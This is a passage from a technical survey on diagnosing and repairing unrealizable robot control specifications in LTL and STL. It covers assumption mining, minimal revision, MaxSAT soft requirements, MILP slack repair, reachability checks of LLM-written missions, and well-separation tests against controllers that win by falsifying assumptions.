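Deadlock and livelock can both occur in DeCastro and colleagues' factory example, where a robot has to keep visiting a stockroom and two workstations but must not enter an occupied workstation. Suppose the robot needs two grid cells to stop. If a workstation becomes occupied when the robot is closer than that, the robot is in deadlock. If people keep entering and leaving both workstations, the robot may be in livelock, repeatedly changing direction without ever reaching either one.

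The program presents its safety revisions in plain sentences, for example that the task is possible as long as nobody is present when the robot is within two metres of the hallway. This is useful because a user is unlikely to know the robot's braking distance. But the assumption about the door requires the door to respond to the robot. That would be reasonable for an automatic door with a sensor, but much less so for one that people push shut without looking. DeCastro and colleagues acknowledge that revisions made without the user may not fit the original intent, and they recommend explaining each revision as the program computes it.

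### Relaxing as little as possible

The other way to repair a specification is to require less of the robot. Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014), in *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, study this for planning, where the robot has no opponent. They write the specification as an automaton with a condition on each transition, such as "in area 3 and not in area 2". A revision can delete parts of these conditions, but it can't add or remove states or transitions. A minimal revision deletes the fewest parts needed to make a plan possible.

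In the first example, a robot has to visit areas 2, 3 and 4 in order and then return to area 1 without crossing area 2. The planner enlarges the areas the robot must avoid and shrinks those it must visit, because the robot can't follow a path exactly. With these margins, the robot can't return from area 4 without crossing area 2. The program found a minimal revision in about a tenth of a second, dropping the requirement to visit area 4. Two other revisions are equally minimal. A user who mainly wanted the robot to visit area 4 would surely prefer one of those, but the measure of minimality doesn't reflect that preference.

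To find a minimal revision, a program can combine the automaton with the map into a graph in which some moves are blocked, then search for the route that requires the fewest deletions. An ordinary shortest-path search can miss this route, because one deletion can unblock many moves but counts only once. Suppose two routes lead to a junction, and each requires two deletions: conditions a and b on the first, a and c on the second. If the rest of the way requires deleting c and d, the total is four deletions by the first route and three by the second. A program that keeps only one route to the junction may keep the wrong one.

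Kim and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm that always finds the minimum is unlikely to exist. They use a modified Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm that keeps one set of deletions for each point in the graph. It always finds a valid revision if there is one, but the revision may not be minimal. They also construct graphs on which three deletions are enough but the algorithm makes arbitrarily many.

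Such graphs seem to be rare. Kim and colleagues compared the algorithm with an exhaustive search on 200 random problems at each of six sizes. Whenever the exhaustive search finished, the algorithm's revision was at most a third larger than the minimum, and usually the same size. On the largest problems, with 529 nodes, the algorithm took less than five seconds each, while the exhaustive search finished only 137 of the 200 within eight hours. The comparison leaves out the hardest problems, since none of those 137 needed more than five deletions, while the algorithm returned revisions with up to 30 deletions on the others.

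More realistic tasks took longer. For a robot that collects data at three places on a road network and uploads it at two others, the graph had 36,824 states and the algorithm ran for about 15 minutes. The revision it returned removed conditions that refer to one of the three collection points.

### Ranked rules

Counting deletions gives every condition equal weight. Suppose a delivery robot can reach a ward either by driving on the wrong side of a corridor or by crossing a room where a patient is asleep. Each route breaks one rule, so the counts are equal, but most people would consider the rule about the patient more important.

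Jana Tumova and four co-authors studied ranked rules in *Least-Violating Control Strategy Synthesis with Safety Rules* in 2013. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2018), in *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe this work as planning over a limited period that aims to violate the prioritised safety rules as little as possible. If the patient's rule ranked higher, the delivery robot would use the wrong side of the corridor. Kim and colleagues describe another planning method from the same year, which assigns each requirement a reward and maximises the total reward. This method discards any requirement that can't be met in full, whereas a minimal revision tries to keep part of it. Kim and Fainekos later added preference levels to their own method, so that it minimises either the sum of the deleted propositions' levels or the highest of those levels.

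### Soft requirements against an opponent

These planners look for a single path, so they can't deal with a passage that someone may block at any moment. Dimitrova and colleagues extend the idea to strategies. The designer divides the specification into a hard part, which the robot must always satisfy, and soft requirements of the form G φ, which it should satisfy as far as possible. This is called maximum realizability.

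Their measure has four levels. The scores in the table are for a specification with three soft requirements.

| How far the controller satisfies G φ | Formula it guarantees | Score |
|---|---|---|
| φ always holds. | G φ | 13 |
| φ fails only finitely many times. | FG φ | 12 |
| φ may keep failing, but also keeps holding. | GF φ | 9 |
| φ may fail for good. | none of these | 0 |

The program fixes the number of states in the controller and expresses the search for such a controller as a MaxSAT problem. MaxSAT is a variant of SAT in which hard clauses must all be true and soft clauses have weights. The solver maximises the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies. With n soft requirements, a controller scores n² for guaranteeing GF φ, another n for guaranteeing FG φ, and one more for guaranteeing G φ. For n = 3, this gives the scores above.

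Dimitrova and colleagues' main example is a museum guide that must repeatedly lead visitors through exhibition 1, then exhibition 2, and back to the entrance. It can't enter exhibition 2 until it has fetched a key from the staff office. Between the exhibitions, it can go through the library or through a narrow passage. The soft requirements are to stay out of the office, out of the library, and out of the passage when it is occupied.

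No controller with two, four or six states satisfies the hard part. The table breaks down the scores of the two larger controllers.

| Soft requirement | 8 states | 10 states |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the office | 12 (enters once) | 12 (enters once) |
| Stay out of the library | 13 (never enters) | 9 (enters on some tours) |
| Stay out of the occupied passage | 0 (always uses the passage) | 9 (uses it on some tours) |
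| Total out of 39 | 25 | 30 |

The 10-state controller has the best possible score, but someone who cares about the library might prefer the 8-state controller, which never enters it. Dimitrova and colleagues point out that reversing the order of importance would favour a controller that fully satisfies one requirement over one that partly satisfies both, and that the right choice depends on the application. The designer has to make this choice before synthesis, by setting the weights.

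The method is also slow. The 8-state controller took 48 minutes, and the solver reached its two-hour limit on the 10-state problem. In a second set of tests, the controller had to keep critical parts of a power network supplied even when a generator failed, and supply the rest where possible. For four sparsely connected networks with limits on switching, the solver timed out on controllers with eight states. These timeouts made little practical difference, because two-state controllers, found in less than a second, scored as high as any larger ones the solver completed.

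### Searching on both sides

AuRUS, a program by Brizzio and colleagues, can change both assumptions and guarantees and works with any LTL formula. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of variants of the specification, combines and mutates them at random, and selects the highest-scoring ones. A mutation might replace "eventually" with "next", or one proposition with another.

The score is a weighted sum of three terms. The most important is whether the variant is satisfiable and realizable. The second is how many subformulas it shares with the original. The third is how many behaviours it shares, which matters because a small edit, such as inserting "not", can reverse a formula's meaning. If #(S, k) is the number of traces of length k that satisfy S, the behavioural similarity between the original S and a variant S′ is

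½ [ #(S ∧ S′, k) / #(S, k) + #(S ∧ S′, k) / #(S′, k) ].

The first fraction falls if the variant forbids behaviours that the original allowed, and the second falls if the variant allows new ones. The similarity is 1 if the two specifications allow the same traces and 0 if they have none in common.

Exact model counting takes too long, so AuRUS estimates the numbers. It translates the formula into an automaton and records in a matrix T the number of transitions between each pair of states. The entries of Tᵏ give the number of paths of length k, and AuRUS adds up those that lead from the start to an accepting state. For G (p ⇒ X q) and k = 4, the estimate is 108 and the exact number is 351. But the estimates mainly have to rank formulas correctly to guide a search. In a test with ten sets of 50 formulas, they gave the same order as exact counting for nine sets and misplaced two formulas in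 the tenth. Estimation took two seconds per set, and exact counting took between one and two and a half hours.

Brizzio and colleagues ran AuRUS ten times on each of 26 unrealizable specifications: five from earlier papers, 13 from a synthesis competition and eight by students programming robots. Each run stopped after 1,000 variants or two hours. Every run found at least one repair, and the average per run ranged from three to more than 600 across the specifications. AuRUS found about 23 times as many repairs as random mutation without the score. For four of the specifications, it found repairs equivalent to ones people had published.

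One test case is a device that shares a resource between two processes. It must eventually grant each process's requests, but never while the resource is unavailable. This specification is unrealizable because the environment can keep the resource unavailable forever. AuRUS can repair it by adding the assumption that the resource is available infinitely often. It can also replace the ban on grants while the resource is unavailable with a ban on granting both processes access at once. The result is realizable too, but the device may then grant access while the resource is unavailable.

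### Choosing a repair

All these methods produce a specification that a controller can provably satisfy, but none can establish that it is the right specification. An added assumption may be false, or a relaxed requirement may be the most important one. Programs that were working correctly produced the ban on the "clear" signal, the bus device that never makes a request and the grants for an unavailable resource.

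Ranking the repairs helps, but some rankings are better justified than others. If one assumption is logically weaker than another, it holds whenever the stronger one does, so it is at least as likely to be true. A designer can therefore prefer GF ¬person to G ¬person. Ranking by the number of deleted conditions or shared traces has no comparable justification. A trace in which the robot runs into someone counts the same as one in which it leaves its camera on. Priorities set by the designer avoid this problem, but only if the designer has thought about every rule in advance.

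Most of the research therefore relies on a person to approve the repair. Alur and colleagues expect the designer to check each assumption, and Brizzio and colleagues say that a domain expert has to review the results. This is easy for the lift when there are two possible assumptions. AuRUS found an average of 303 repairs for the same lift, so Brizzio and colleagues suggest showing the engineer the ten with the highest scores. Their evaluation measures how similar those repairs are to the original specification, not whether an engineer would choose a good one. Alur and colleagues picked the best assumptions in their case studies themselves.

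Another safeguard is to monitor the assumptions while the robot is running. Researchers have used mined assumptions to warn a driver that an automatic controller may soon need help. But a monitor can't detect that GF ¬person is false, because the view might still clear later. It can detect a violation of G (person ⇒ X ¬person) as soon as someone stays in view for a second step, but this assumption is stronger and so less likely to hold. Monitoring assumptions doesn't help if the mistake was to relax a guarantee, because the robot can then do what the original specification prohibited while every assumption holds.

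## Requirements with times and distances: synthesis, diagnosis and repair by optimisation

An assumption such as GF ¬person would be easier to monitor if it had a deadline, such as the view clearing within 60 seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) can express such deadlines, as well as limits on distance, speed and other measured quantities. Synthesis from STL usually involves solving a numerical optimisation problem instead of a game over true-or-false propositions. If the problem has no solution, the same mathematics can be used to suggest how many metres or seconds to relax a requirement by.

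### STL and its robustness value

Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004 for monitoring continuous signals. Its basic statements are predicates, which compare a measured quantity with a threshold. An example is d ≥ 0.5, where d is a robot's distance from a wall in metres. Each temporal operator has a time interval, counted from the present moment. G[0,3] (d ≥ 0.5) means that the robot stays at least half a metre from the wall for the next three seconds, and F[0,3] (d ≤ 0.75) means that it comes within 75 centimetres at some point in that time. Operators can be nested, so F[0,2] G[0,8] P means that P holds throughout some eight-second period that begins within the next two seconds.

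An STL formula also has a robustness value, a number that measures how comfortably a signal satisfies the formula or how badly it fails. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*, give the standard rules:

- The robustness of a predicate is its margin. For d ≥ 0.5, that is d − 0.5.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smallest value of its parts, and "or" takes the largest.
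- G takes the smallest value over its interval, and F takes the largest.

A positive result means the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative one means it doesn't. Suppose the robot has to inspect the wall, so it must meet both requirements above, and we measure its distance once a second.

| | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | |
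| Margin for d ≥ 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 (smallest, for G) |
| Margin for d ≤ 0.75 | −0.45 | −0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 (largest, for F) |

The robustness of the whole task is 0.05, the smaller of the two results. The robot succeeds, but an error of more than five centimetres in its position at two seconds could make it fail.

Both margins here are in metres. In a formula that also limits speed, "and" compares metres with metres per second, so the result depends partly on the choice of units. The same problem affects repairs.

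### From a formula to a mixed-integer program

*Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, 2016) builds on an established translation of STL into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Solving a MILP means finding numbers, some of which must be whole, that minimise a given quantity while satisfying linear constraints. MILPs are NP-hard in general, but commercial solvers handle them well.

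The translation first fixes a time step and a horizon, which is the number of steps to plan ahead. The robot's dynamics become equations that link its state at each step to its state at the next. For example, the speed at the next step is the current speed plus the acceleration times the length of the step. If the dynamics aren't linear, the program replaces them with a linear approximation around the robot's current state.

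The formula needs whole-number variables because it contains choices. For each predicate and each step, the program adds a variable z that must be 0 or 1. If m is the predicate's margin and M is a very large constant, Wu and Lyu's version adds two constraints:

m ≥ −M(1 − z) and m ≤ Mz.

The variable z records whether the predicate is true. When z is 1, the first constraint requires m ≥ 0, so the predicate holds, and the second has no effect. When z is 0, the second requires m ≤ 0 and the first has no effect.

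Further constraints combine these variables. A variable z represents "all of z₁, …, zₙ are true" if it satisfies z ≤ zᵢ for each i and z ≥ 1 − n + (z₁ + … + zₙ). "Always" is then an "and" over all the steps in its interval, and "eventually" is an "or" over them. Ghosh and colleagues encode the robustness value itself in a similar way, using 0–1 variables to pick out the smallest or largest of several margins. The solver can then search for the safest plan or the most damaging disturbance.

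The number of 0–1 variables grows with the number of predicates and the number of steps. In one of Wu and Lyu's driving problems, with 20 steps and ten predicted futures for the other road users, the program had 1,029 variables and 1,321 constraints, and the solver took 0.1 seconds. Problems with long horizons are much harder to solve. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables* (Kurtz and Lin, 2022) reduces the computation with an encoding that needs fewer 0–1 variables.

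### Planning again at every step

The solution to the MILP is a fixed sequence of inputs, such as accelerations for the next ten steps. Model predictive control turns it into a feedback controller. The robot applies only the first input, measures its new state, and solves the problem again with the horizon moved one step forward. If something pushes the robot off course, the next plan starts from the state it measured after the push.

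This gives a weaker guarantee than a GR(1) strategy, which covers endless play from the start. A plan that satisfies the specification up to the horizon can still lead to a state from which no plan does. For example, a car that plans two seconds ahead may accelerate towards an obstacle three seconds away without violating the specification, and be unable to stop by the next step. In both of Ghosh and colleagues' driving tests, the solver found plans at first but failed partway through the manoeuvre. Yin and colleagues describe robust versions of model predictive control designed to keep the problem feasible under disturbances, but they identify long horizons as the main bottleneck.

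Planning over a finite horizon cannot enforce GF kitchen, just as a finite recording cannot show a violation of it. A designer would have to replace this requirement with a deadline, such as a visit every ten minutes, and make the horizon long enough to include the next visit.

### Planning against an opponent

So far the plan assumes that the program can predict the environment. If it can't, the inputs have to work for every disturbance the assumptions allow. There are usually infinitely many, so Ghosh and colleagues use a loop that collects the troublesome ones:

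1. Find a sequence of inputs and a disturbance that together satisfy the specification. If there are none, the specification is unsatisfiable.
2. Keep the inputs fixed and find the disturbance that makes the robustness as low as possible.
3. If the robustness is still positive, the inputs work against every disturbance, and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, add the disturbance to a list, look for inputs that work against everything on the list, and return to step 2. If there are no such inputs, synthesis has failed.

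Each round solves ordinary MILPs. The loop may never end, so the program stops it after a set number of rounds.

This is stricter than the GR(1) game because one sequence of inputs has to work against every disturbance, whereas in the game the robot can respond to each disturbance as it arrives. The program may therefore be infeasible even when the robot could complete the task by reacting, which the real controller does when it replans at the next step.

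Wu and Lyu use sampling instead of planning for the worst case. Their controller plans against ten predicted futures and then tests the plan on new ones. If the plan passes on 59 independent samples, the probability of a violation is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. In their test, the estimated probability was below 5% for 250 of the 251 plans that had passed. The bound holds only if people behave like the samples. A 5% chance of a violation per plan would also be far too high for a car, and lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million samples by the same formula.

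### Finding the conflict and measuring it

When the MILP has no solution, Ghosh and colleagues' program works out why and proposes new numbers for the specification:

1. The solver returns an irreducibly inconsistent system (IIS), a set of constraints that can't all hold but could if any one were removed. It is the numerical counterpart of an unrealizable core.
2. The program traces each constraint back to the predicate that produced it and the times at which that predicate matters.
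3. It adds a slack variable to every constraint that comes from those predicates. A slack of 0.2 lets the robot miss a threshold by 0.2 at that step.
4. The solver minimises the total slack. If there is still no solution, the program looks for another IIS and adds more slack variables.
5. The program reads the slacks back as changes to the formula.

The designer can exclude some constraints from this process. The laws of motion, for example, never get slack variables, because editing the specification cannot change them.

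The last step can repair a requirement's threshold or its time interval. In a race example from the same paper, a car starts at rest and can accelerate at no more than 1 m/s², but must always be moving at 0.5 m/s or faster. With steps of 0.2 seconds, the slacks are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.11 at the first three steps and zero from 0.6 seconds on. To repair the threshold, the program subtracts the largest slack, which lowers the minimum speed to −0.01 m/s and allows the car to stand still forever. To repair the time interval, the program keeps only the period without slack, so the car must reach 0.5 m/s by 0.6 seconds and stay at least that fast. This preserves most of the requirement.

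The program can also change an assumption. The car has to meet its minimum speed only if the other car starts at 0.5 m/s or more, and the other car starts at 0.55 m/s. If the designer penalises changes to guarantees more than changes to assumptions, the program raises the threshold in the assumption from 0.5 to 0.56 m/s. The assumption is then false, so the car no longer has to meet its minimum speed. This repair is vacuous in the situation that prompted it, although Ghosh and colleagues say they restrict the possible repairs to rule out vacuous ones.

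### Soundness and completeness

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete. Soundness means that the repaired specification is feasible at the time when the original failed, and that the repair is minimal. Completeness means that the method finds a minimal repair of the permitted kind whenever one exists.

The program changes only thresholds and time intervals, so it can't add an exception or remove a rule. Minimality applies to one kind of change at a time. A threshold repair has the smallest total slack, but the quality of an interval repair depends on the slacks it comes from, because the solver minimises their total size and not the number of steps that need them. With an opponent, the program returns "unknown" if the search loop doesn't finish within its limit.

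More importantly, "feasible" refers to the sampled problem over one horizon. The theorems don't cover later plans or what happens between samples.

### Two cars at an intersection

In Ghosh and colleagues' main example, two cars start at rest, each one metre from the centre of an intersection. The controlled car drives north, and the other drives east with a constant acceleration of 2 m/s². The specification requires that the cars never be within half a metre of the centre at the same time, and that the controlled car's acceleration stay between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². The program plans ten steps of 0.2 seconds.

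It finds no solution. The other car is within half a metre of the centre from about 0.71 to 1.22 seconds. The controlled car would have to get through before then or arrive afterwards, but its acceleration limits rule out both options.

The repair with the least slack shrinks the forbidden box. The original rule forbids the controlled car's position y and the other car's position x, both measured from the centre, from being between −0.5 and 0.5 at the same time. The new rule forbids only the positions where y is between −0.24 and 0.5 and x is between −0.5 and 0.43. The table gives the positions when the controlled car accelerates at 1.5 m/s².

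| Time | Other car, x | Controlled car, y | Both in the original box? | Both in the reduced box? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | −0.36 | −0.52 | no | no |
| 1.0 s | 0.00 | −0.25 | yes | no |
| 1.2 s | 0.44 | 0.08 | yes | no |
| 1.4 s | 0.96 | 0.47 | no | no |

At 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, the new limits exclude one of the cars by just a centimetre. At 1.0 seconds, the other car is at the centre of the intersection and the controlled car is 25 centimetres away. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the cars won't collide and that the original requirement was too demanding, but the model treats cars as points, and only the box kept them a realistic distance apart. The repair is numerically small because it removes just enough of that safety margin to make the task feasible.

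The alternative is to keep the box unchanged and lower the minimum acceleration from 1.5 to 0.68 m/s². The controlled car then approaches slowly and lets the other one pass, as a careful driver would. The program doesn't select this repair by itself because the repair needs slack of 0.82 at every step, compared with a total of 0.26 + 0.07 = 0.33 for changing the box. This compares metres with metres per second squared. If the designer had measured time in tenths of a second, the acceleration figures would have been a hundred times smaller and the program would have selected the lower minimum acceleration instead.

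Designers can prevent such results by giving each requirement a weight. A high weight heavily penalises slack in that requirement, and leaving the slack variable out of the program makes the requirement impossible to change. If the designer protects the box in this way, the program has to change the acceleration limit instead. The weights serve the same purpose as the rankings of LTL requirements, and they also make slack in different units comparable.

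### Driving and aircraft power

Ghosh and colleagues' two driving tests use such protection. In the first, a car must change lanes on a busy road, with limits of 1 on both its speed and its acceleration. After 1.2 seconds, the solver finds no plan that avoids the car coming up behind in the other lane. The IIS contains 39 constraints. The program raises the acceleration limit to 3.5 and the speed limit to 1.54, and the car changes lanes without a collision.

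In the second test, the car turns left across oncoming traffic. It waits in the middle of the intersection for the other cars to pass, the light turns red, and after 2.1 seconds it has no legal move. The researchers had ruled out changes to the traffic light rules, so the program raises the acceleration limit to 11.9 and the speed limit to 2.42. The car can then turn before the oncoming cars arrive.

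The second repair makes the task feasible by allowing the car to accelerate almost twelve times as hard. If the original limit described what the car's engine and tyres can do, that car can't meet the repaired specification. Human drivers often rely on an exception that lets a car already in the intersection clear it after the light changes. The program couldn't have proposed that exception even if it had been allowed to change the traffic rules, because it can only change numbers. Diagnosis and repair took two seconds in the first test and five in the second, which is fast enough for design work but too slow for a moving car.

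The method seems better suited to the third case, an aircraft's power supply. Two generators feed the aircraft's electrical buses through switches called contactors. If the right generator fails, the controller has to reconnect an essential bus to the left generator within 100 milliseconds. It must first open one contactor to isolate the failed generator, confirm that the contactor is open, and then close another. The specification assumes that each contactor takes up to 80 milliseconds to open or close, so the bus could be without power for up to 160 milliseconds.

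The program finds this worst case and suggests either assuming that contactors respond within 40 milliseconds or allowing the bus to be without power for 160 milliseconds. The whole analysis took 326 seconds and required solving six optimisation problems. Engineers can use data sheets to check whether faster contactors are available or whether the equipment on the bus can tolerate the longer interruption. They cannot judge whether 25 centimetres is enough space between two cars without knowing the size of the cars.

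### What happens between the samples

The intersection repair also fails between the sampled times. At 1.05 seconds, the other car is 10 centimetres past the centre. With any acceleration between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s², the controlled car is between 17 centimetres before the centre and 38 centimetres beyond it. Both cars are therefore inside even the reduced box, so the repaired specification can't be satisfied in continuous time. The solver accepts it because it checks only the positions at 1.0 and 1.2 seconds. Lowering the minimum acceleration to 0.68 m/s² comes much closer to working, since both cars are then in the original box for only about a hundredth of a second.

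Malik (2026) studied this problem in *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair*, using a new implementation of Ghosh and colleagues' method. In Malik's example, a robot must reach a region within two seconds and stay there for eight. At its top speed of 2 m/s in each direction, the robot needs 3.75 seconds to reach it, so the smallest sufficient repair is to extend the deadline by 1.75 seconds. The table compares this repair with the results of the sampled method and Malik's own method.

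| | Smallest sufficient repair | Sampled MILP repair | Malik's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest start of the stay | 3.75 s | 13.8 s | 16.6 s |
| Length of the stay | 8 s | 6.2 s | 8 s |
| Does the computed path satisfy the formula between samples? | – | no | yes |
| Computing time | – | 1.07 s | 0.0002 s |

The sampled repair shortens the stay even though the robot only needed more time to arrive. Its path also drifts out of the region between two samples, but only by five millimetres. In Malik's tests on a simulated drone, the MILP method completed 30 of 54 runs, and in 26 of those the path violated the repaired formula between samples. A designer could deal with gaps of a few millimetres by requiring a small positive robustness at every sample. In the intersection example, however, the controlled car travels 33 centimetres between samples, so the designer would need a much larger margin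 or shorter steps. Computation time rises quickly as the steps get shorter. With steps of 0.1 seconds, diagnosis and repair took about 3 seconds for a 10-second task and 40 seconds for a 50-second task. With steps of 0.02 seconds, the method didn't finish any of the tasks in that test.

Malik's method converts each time limit into a distance instead of using time steps. The conversion rule is based on how fast the robot is guaranteed to approach a boundary or might drift away from one. With the settings in the example, T seconds correspond to (0.48 T)^1.25 metres. The robot starts 7 metres short of the region in one direction. The two-second deadline allows for 0.95 metres of that distance, and the eight-second stay requires a buffer of 5.38 metres, so the robot is 7 − 0.95 + 5.38 = 11.43 metres short. Converting this distance back into time gives an extension of 14.6 seconds. The method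 extends deadlines first and shortens a required stay only if no permitted extension is enough.

The method is overly cautious, since 1.75 seconds would have been enough. In a test with 1,000 random starting states, it never accepted an infeasible task, but it rejected about 44% of the feasible ones, so a rejection doesn't mean that the task is impossible. The guarantee also depends on the robot having a controller that can follow Malik's rule for all its requirements at once. Malik built and checked such a controller for one drone task.

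### Later deadlines, dropped tasks and shared risks

*Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2022) changes what the repair minimises. The method keeps the distances and other thresholds, relaxes only the timing, and minimises the total timing change across all subtasks. It can modify a time interval or, if necessary, remove a subtask. This suits a delivery robot, for which arriving late is usually better than stopping short of the door. It is less suitable for a rule about keeping away from people, because changing when the rule applies means switching it off for a while.

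Partial satisfaction methods select which parts of the specification to give up. Cardona and Vasile do this for teams of robots, using a fixed order of priority. In *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, Wu and Lyu (2026) object that a fixed order can't adapt to the situation. Their controller always enforces non-negotiable requirements and allows slack in negotiable ones. It first finds the smallest total slack that makes a plan possible, as Ghosh and colleagues do.

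Several plans can have the same total slack, and the plan with the least slack isn't necessarily the safest. In one of Wu and Lyu's simulations, a car is waiting at a red light when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind, and a traffic rule forbids the car to enter the emergency lane. Under the plan with the least slack, the car enters that lane as little as possible, which leaves it at risk of being hit. Wu and Lyu therefore let the controller use somewhat more slack than the minimum and choose among plans by the risk to each road user. They calculate this risk from the probability of a collision, its severity and how vulnerable the person is. Under the resulting plan, the car drives further into the emergency lane and gets out of the way.

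Their second paper, on planning with sampled futures, adds an upper limit to each slack, so a two-metre safety distance might shrink to one metre but no further. In its main test, a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that has an ambulance close behind it. An emergency stop leads to a collision with the ambulance, and under the plan with the least slack, the car nearly hits the pedestrian. The third controller solves the problem repeatedly, each time minimising the collision risk for one road user while capping the risk for the others. It then discards every plan that is riskier than another plan for at least one road user and safer for none. Of the remaining plans, it picks the one closest to what the car was already doing, and the car leaves its lane and safely avoids both.

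This requires solving many more optimisation problems. The search took 2.7 seconds in the test with the pedestrian and 44.8 seconds in a highway test with three other road users. The simulated car needed a new plan every 0.1 seconds, so Wu and Lyu computed the plans in advance.

### Checking a mission written by a language model

A language model can turn an impossible request into a well-formed formula. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) check such formulas before planning starts and identify the part that can't be satisfied.

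Their program splits the formula into simpler parts joined by "and". For each part, it computes a backward reachable tube, which is the set of all states from which the robot can satisfy that part despite disturbances. The computation accounts for the robot's dynamics and the obstacles on the map. If the robot's starting state is outside the tube, that part is infeasible, and the program passes it to the language model, which explains the problem to the user. If every part is feasible, a MILP planner computes the route.

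In one test, a school bus has to visit three places within 30 minutes, starting at 8:30. One of them lies behind a school zone that is closed until 9:00, so the mission is impossible. GPT-4o wrote an STL formula for the mission and labelled the mission feasible, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 gave uncertain answers. The reachability check correctly rejected all three models' formulas. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might well detect the problem without the check.

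In another test, Choi and colleagues changed a feasible drone mission so that the drone had to be in two distant areas at once. The program found that no starting state satisfied this part of the formula and that all the other parts were feasible. The language model then told the user that the two areas were too far apart and suggested visiting them separately or dropping one.

The check can accept an infeasible mission, because every part may be feasible while the whole isn't, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a drone might be able to reach either of two places within ten seconds, but not both. The check can also reject a feasible mission, because some of the splitting rules make the formula stricter. "Stay out of the yard until you have reached the gate" becomes "stay out of the yard for the whole period, and reach the gate". If the drone's next destination is in the yard,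 the program will report a conflict that isn't in the user's instructions. The safest setting splits only formulas of the form "always a and b", which doesn't change their meaning.

Splitting the formula also makes planning faster. In one experiment, the planner took 286 seconds with the language model's original formula and 41 seconds with the split version. In another, the average fell from 54 seconds to 24 with the safest setting.

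The feasibility check also does not show that the formula matches the user's request. In the school bus test, the prompt included a construction zone where work would not begin until the next day, so the bus could drive through it. But GPT-4o's formula kept the bus out of that zone for the first 13 minutes. On a different map, a mistake like this could have forced a long detour, and the formula would still have passed the check if the detour fitted within the half hour.

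## Checking a controller that synthesis has declared correct

A controller can fail at a task even when its formula matches the request exactly. Synthesis proves that the guarantees hold whenever the assumptions do, and a controller can meet that condition by making an assumption false.

### Winning by blocking the environment

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze of six cells, arranged in two rows of three. Walls separate the rows except in the middle column. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The specification assumes that the other robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners, and neither robot can enter an occupied cell. A sensible controller waits until the other robot has gone through the middle, then sends its own robot through.

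Slugs produced a different controller. If the other robot moves to the upper row, the controlled robot drives into the lower left corner and stays there permanently. If the other robot doesn't move at the start, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage. Either way, the other robot can no longer reach one of its corners, so the assumption is false and the controller meets its specification without the controlled robot ever visiting the upper left corner.

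The strict rules of the GR(1) game allow this because the robot breaks no safety guarantee. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives a smaller example. Its specification assumes that requests keep arriving, and that no new request arrives while an earlier one is waiting for a grant. The system has to grant each request eventually, but it can win by never granting anything, because after one unanswered request no others can arrive and the first assumption fails.

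The simplest case is an assumption about the system's own output, such as "the output comes on at some point", which the system can falsify by leaving the output off. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) therefore requires that some environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. Programs that repair a specification by adding assumptions need to check for this as well as for contradictions.

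### Testing for well-separation

A specification is well-separated if the robot can't force the environment to break an assumption from any reachable state. Tel Aviv University's user guide for Spectra has an example in which a vehicle senses whether it is at a station. It includes these two assumptions:

- GF station: the vehicle is at a station infinitely often.
- G (stop ⇒ (X station ⇔ station)): the reading doesn't change while the motor is stopped.

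If the vehicle stops between stations and never starts again, the reading stays false under the second assumption, so the first assumption fails, even though both sound obviously true.

A program can detect this with the ordinary synthesis algorithm:

1. Keep all the assumptions.
2. Remove the robot's initial and safety guarantees, so that every output is legal.
3. Replace its liveness guarantees with GF false, a goal that no robot can reach.
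4. Compute the states from which the robot wins.
5. Check whether play can reach any of those states while the environment obeys its initial and safety assumptions. If it can, the specification is not well-separated.

The robot can't win this game by reaching its goal, so it can only win by making an assumption fail. With the two station assumptions, it wins from states where the vehicle is stopped away from a station. The environment can avoid those states only by reporting a station at every step, because the robot can respond to any other reading by stopping.

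Spectra can also find a core, a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem. The full example has five assumptions, and the two above form a core. Another core consists of the assumptions that dropping cargo turns the cargo sensor on and that backing up turns it off. If the vehicle does both at once, no sensor reading satisfies both assumptions. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, ran their analysis on 79 specifications and found that the problem is common.

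A specification can also fail this test for a harmless reason, because the test ignores the robot's safety guarantees. Conner and colleagues found this with a delivery robot whose specification assumes that it never carries two items at once. In the test, the robot can grab a second item and violate the assumption. The real controller can't, because a guarantee forbids grabbing while the robot is carrying something. They rewrote the assumption to restrict the next inputs instead of the current ones, so that the environment could report the second grab as a failure. The warning about this assumption then disappeared in all seven versions of the specification they tried, and synthesis returned the same controllers as before.

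### Controllers that leave the assumptions achievable

Bloem and colleagues set four goals for a controller. It should meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, meet them as well as possible when the assumptions fail, keep trying when it can't be sure of success, and help the environment satisfy the assumptions. None of the eleven approaches they compared achieved all four, and plain synthesis achieves only the first.

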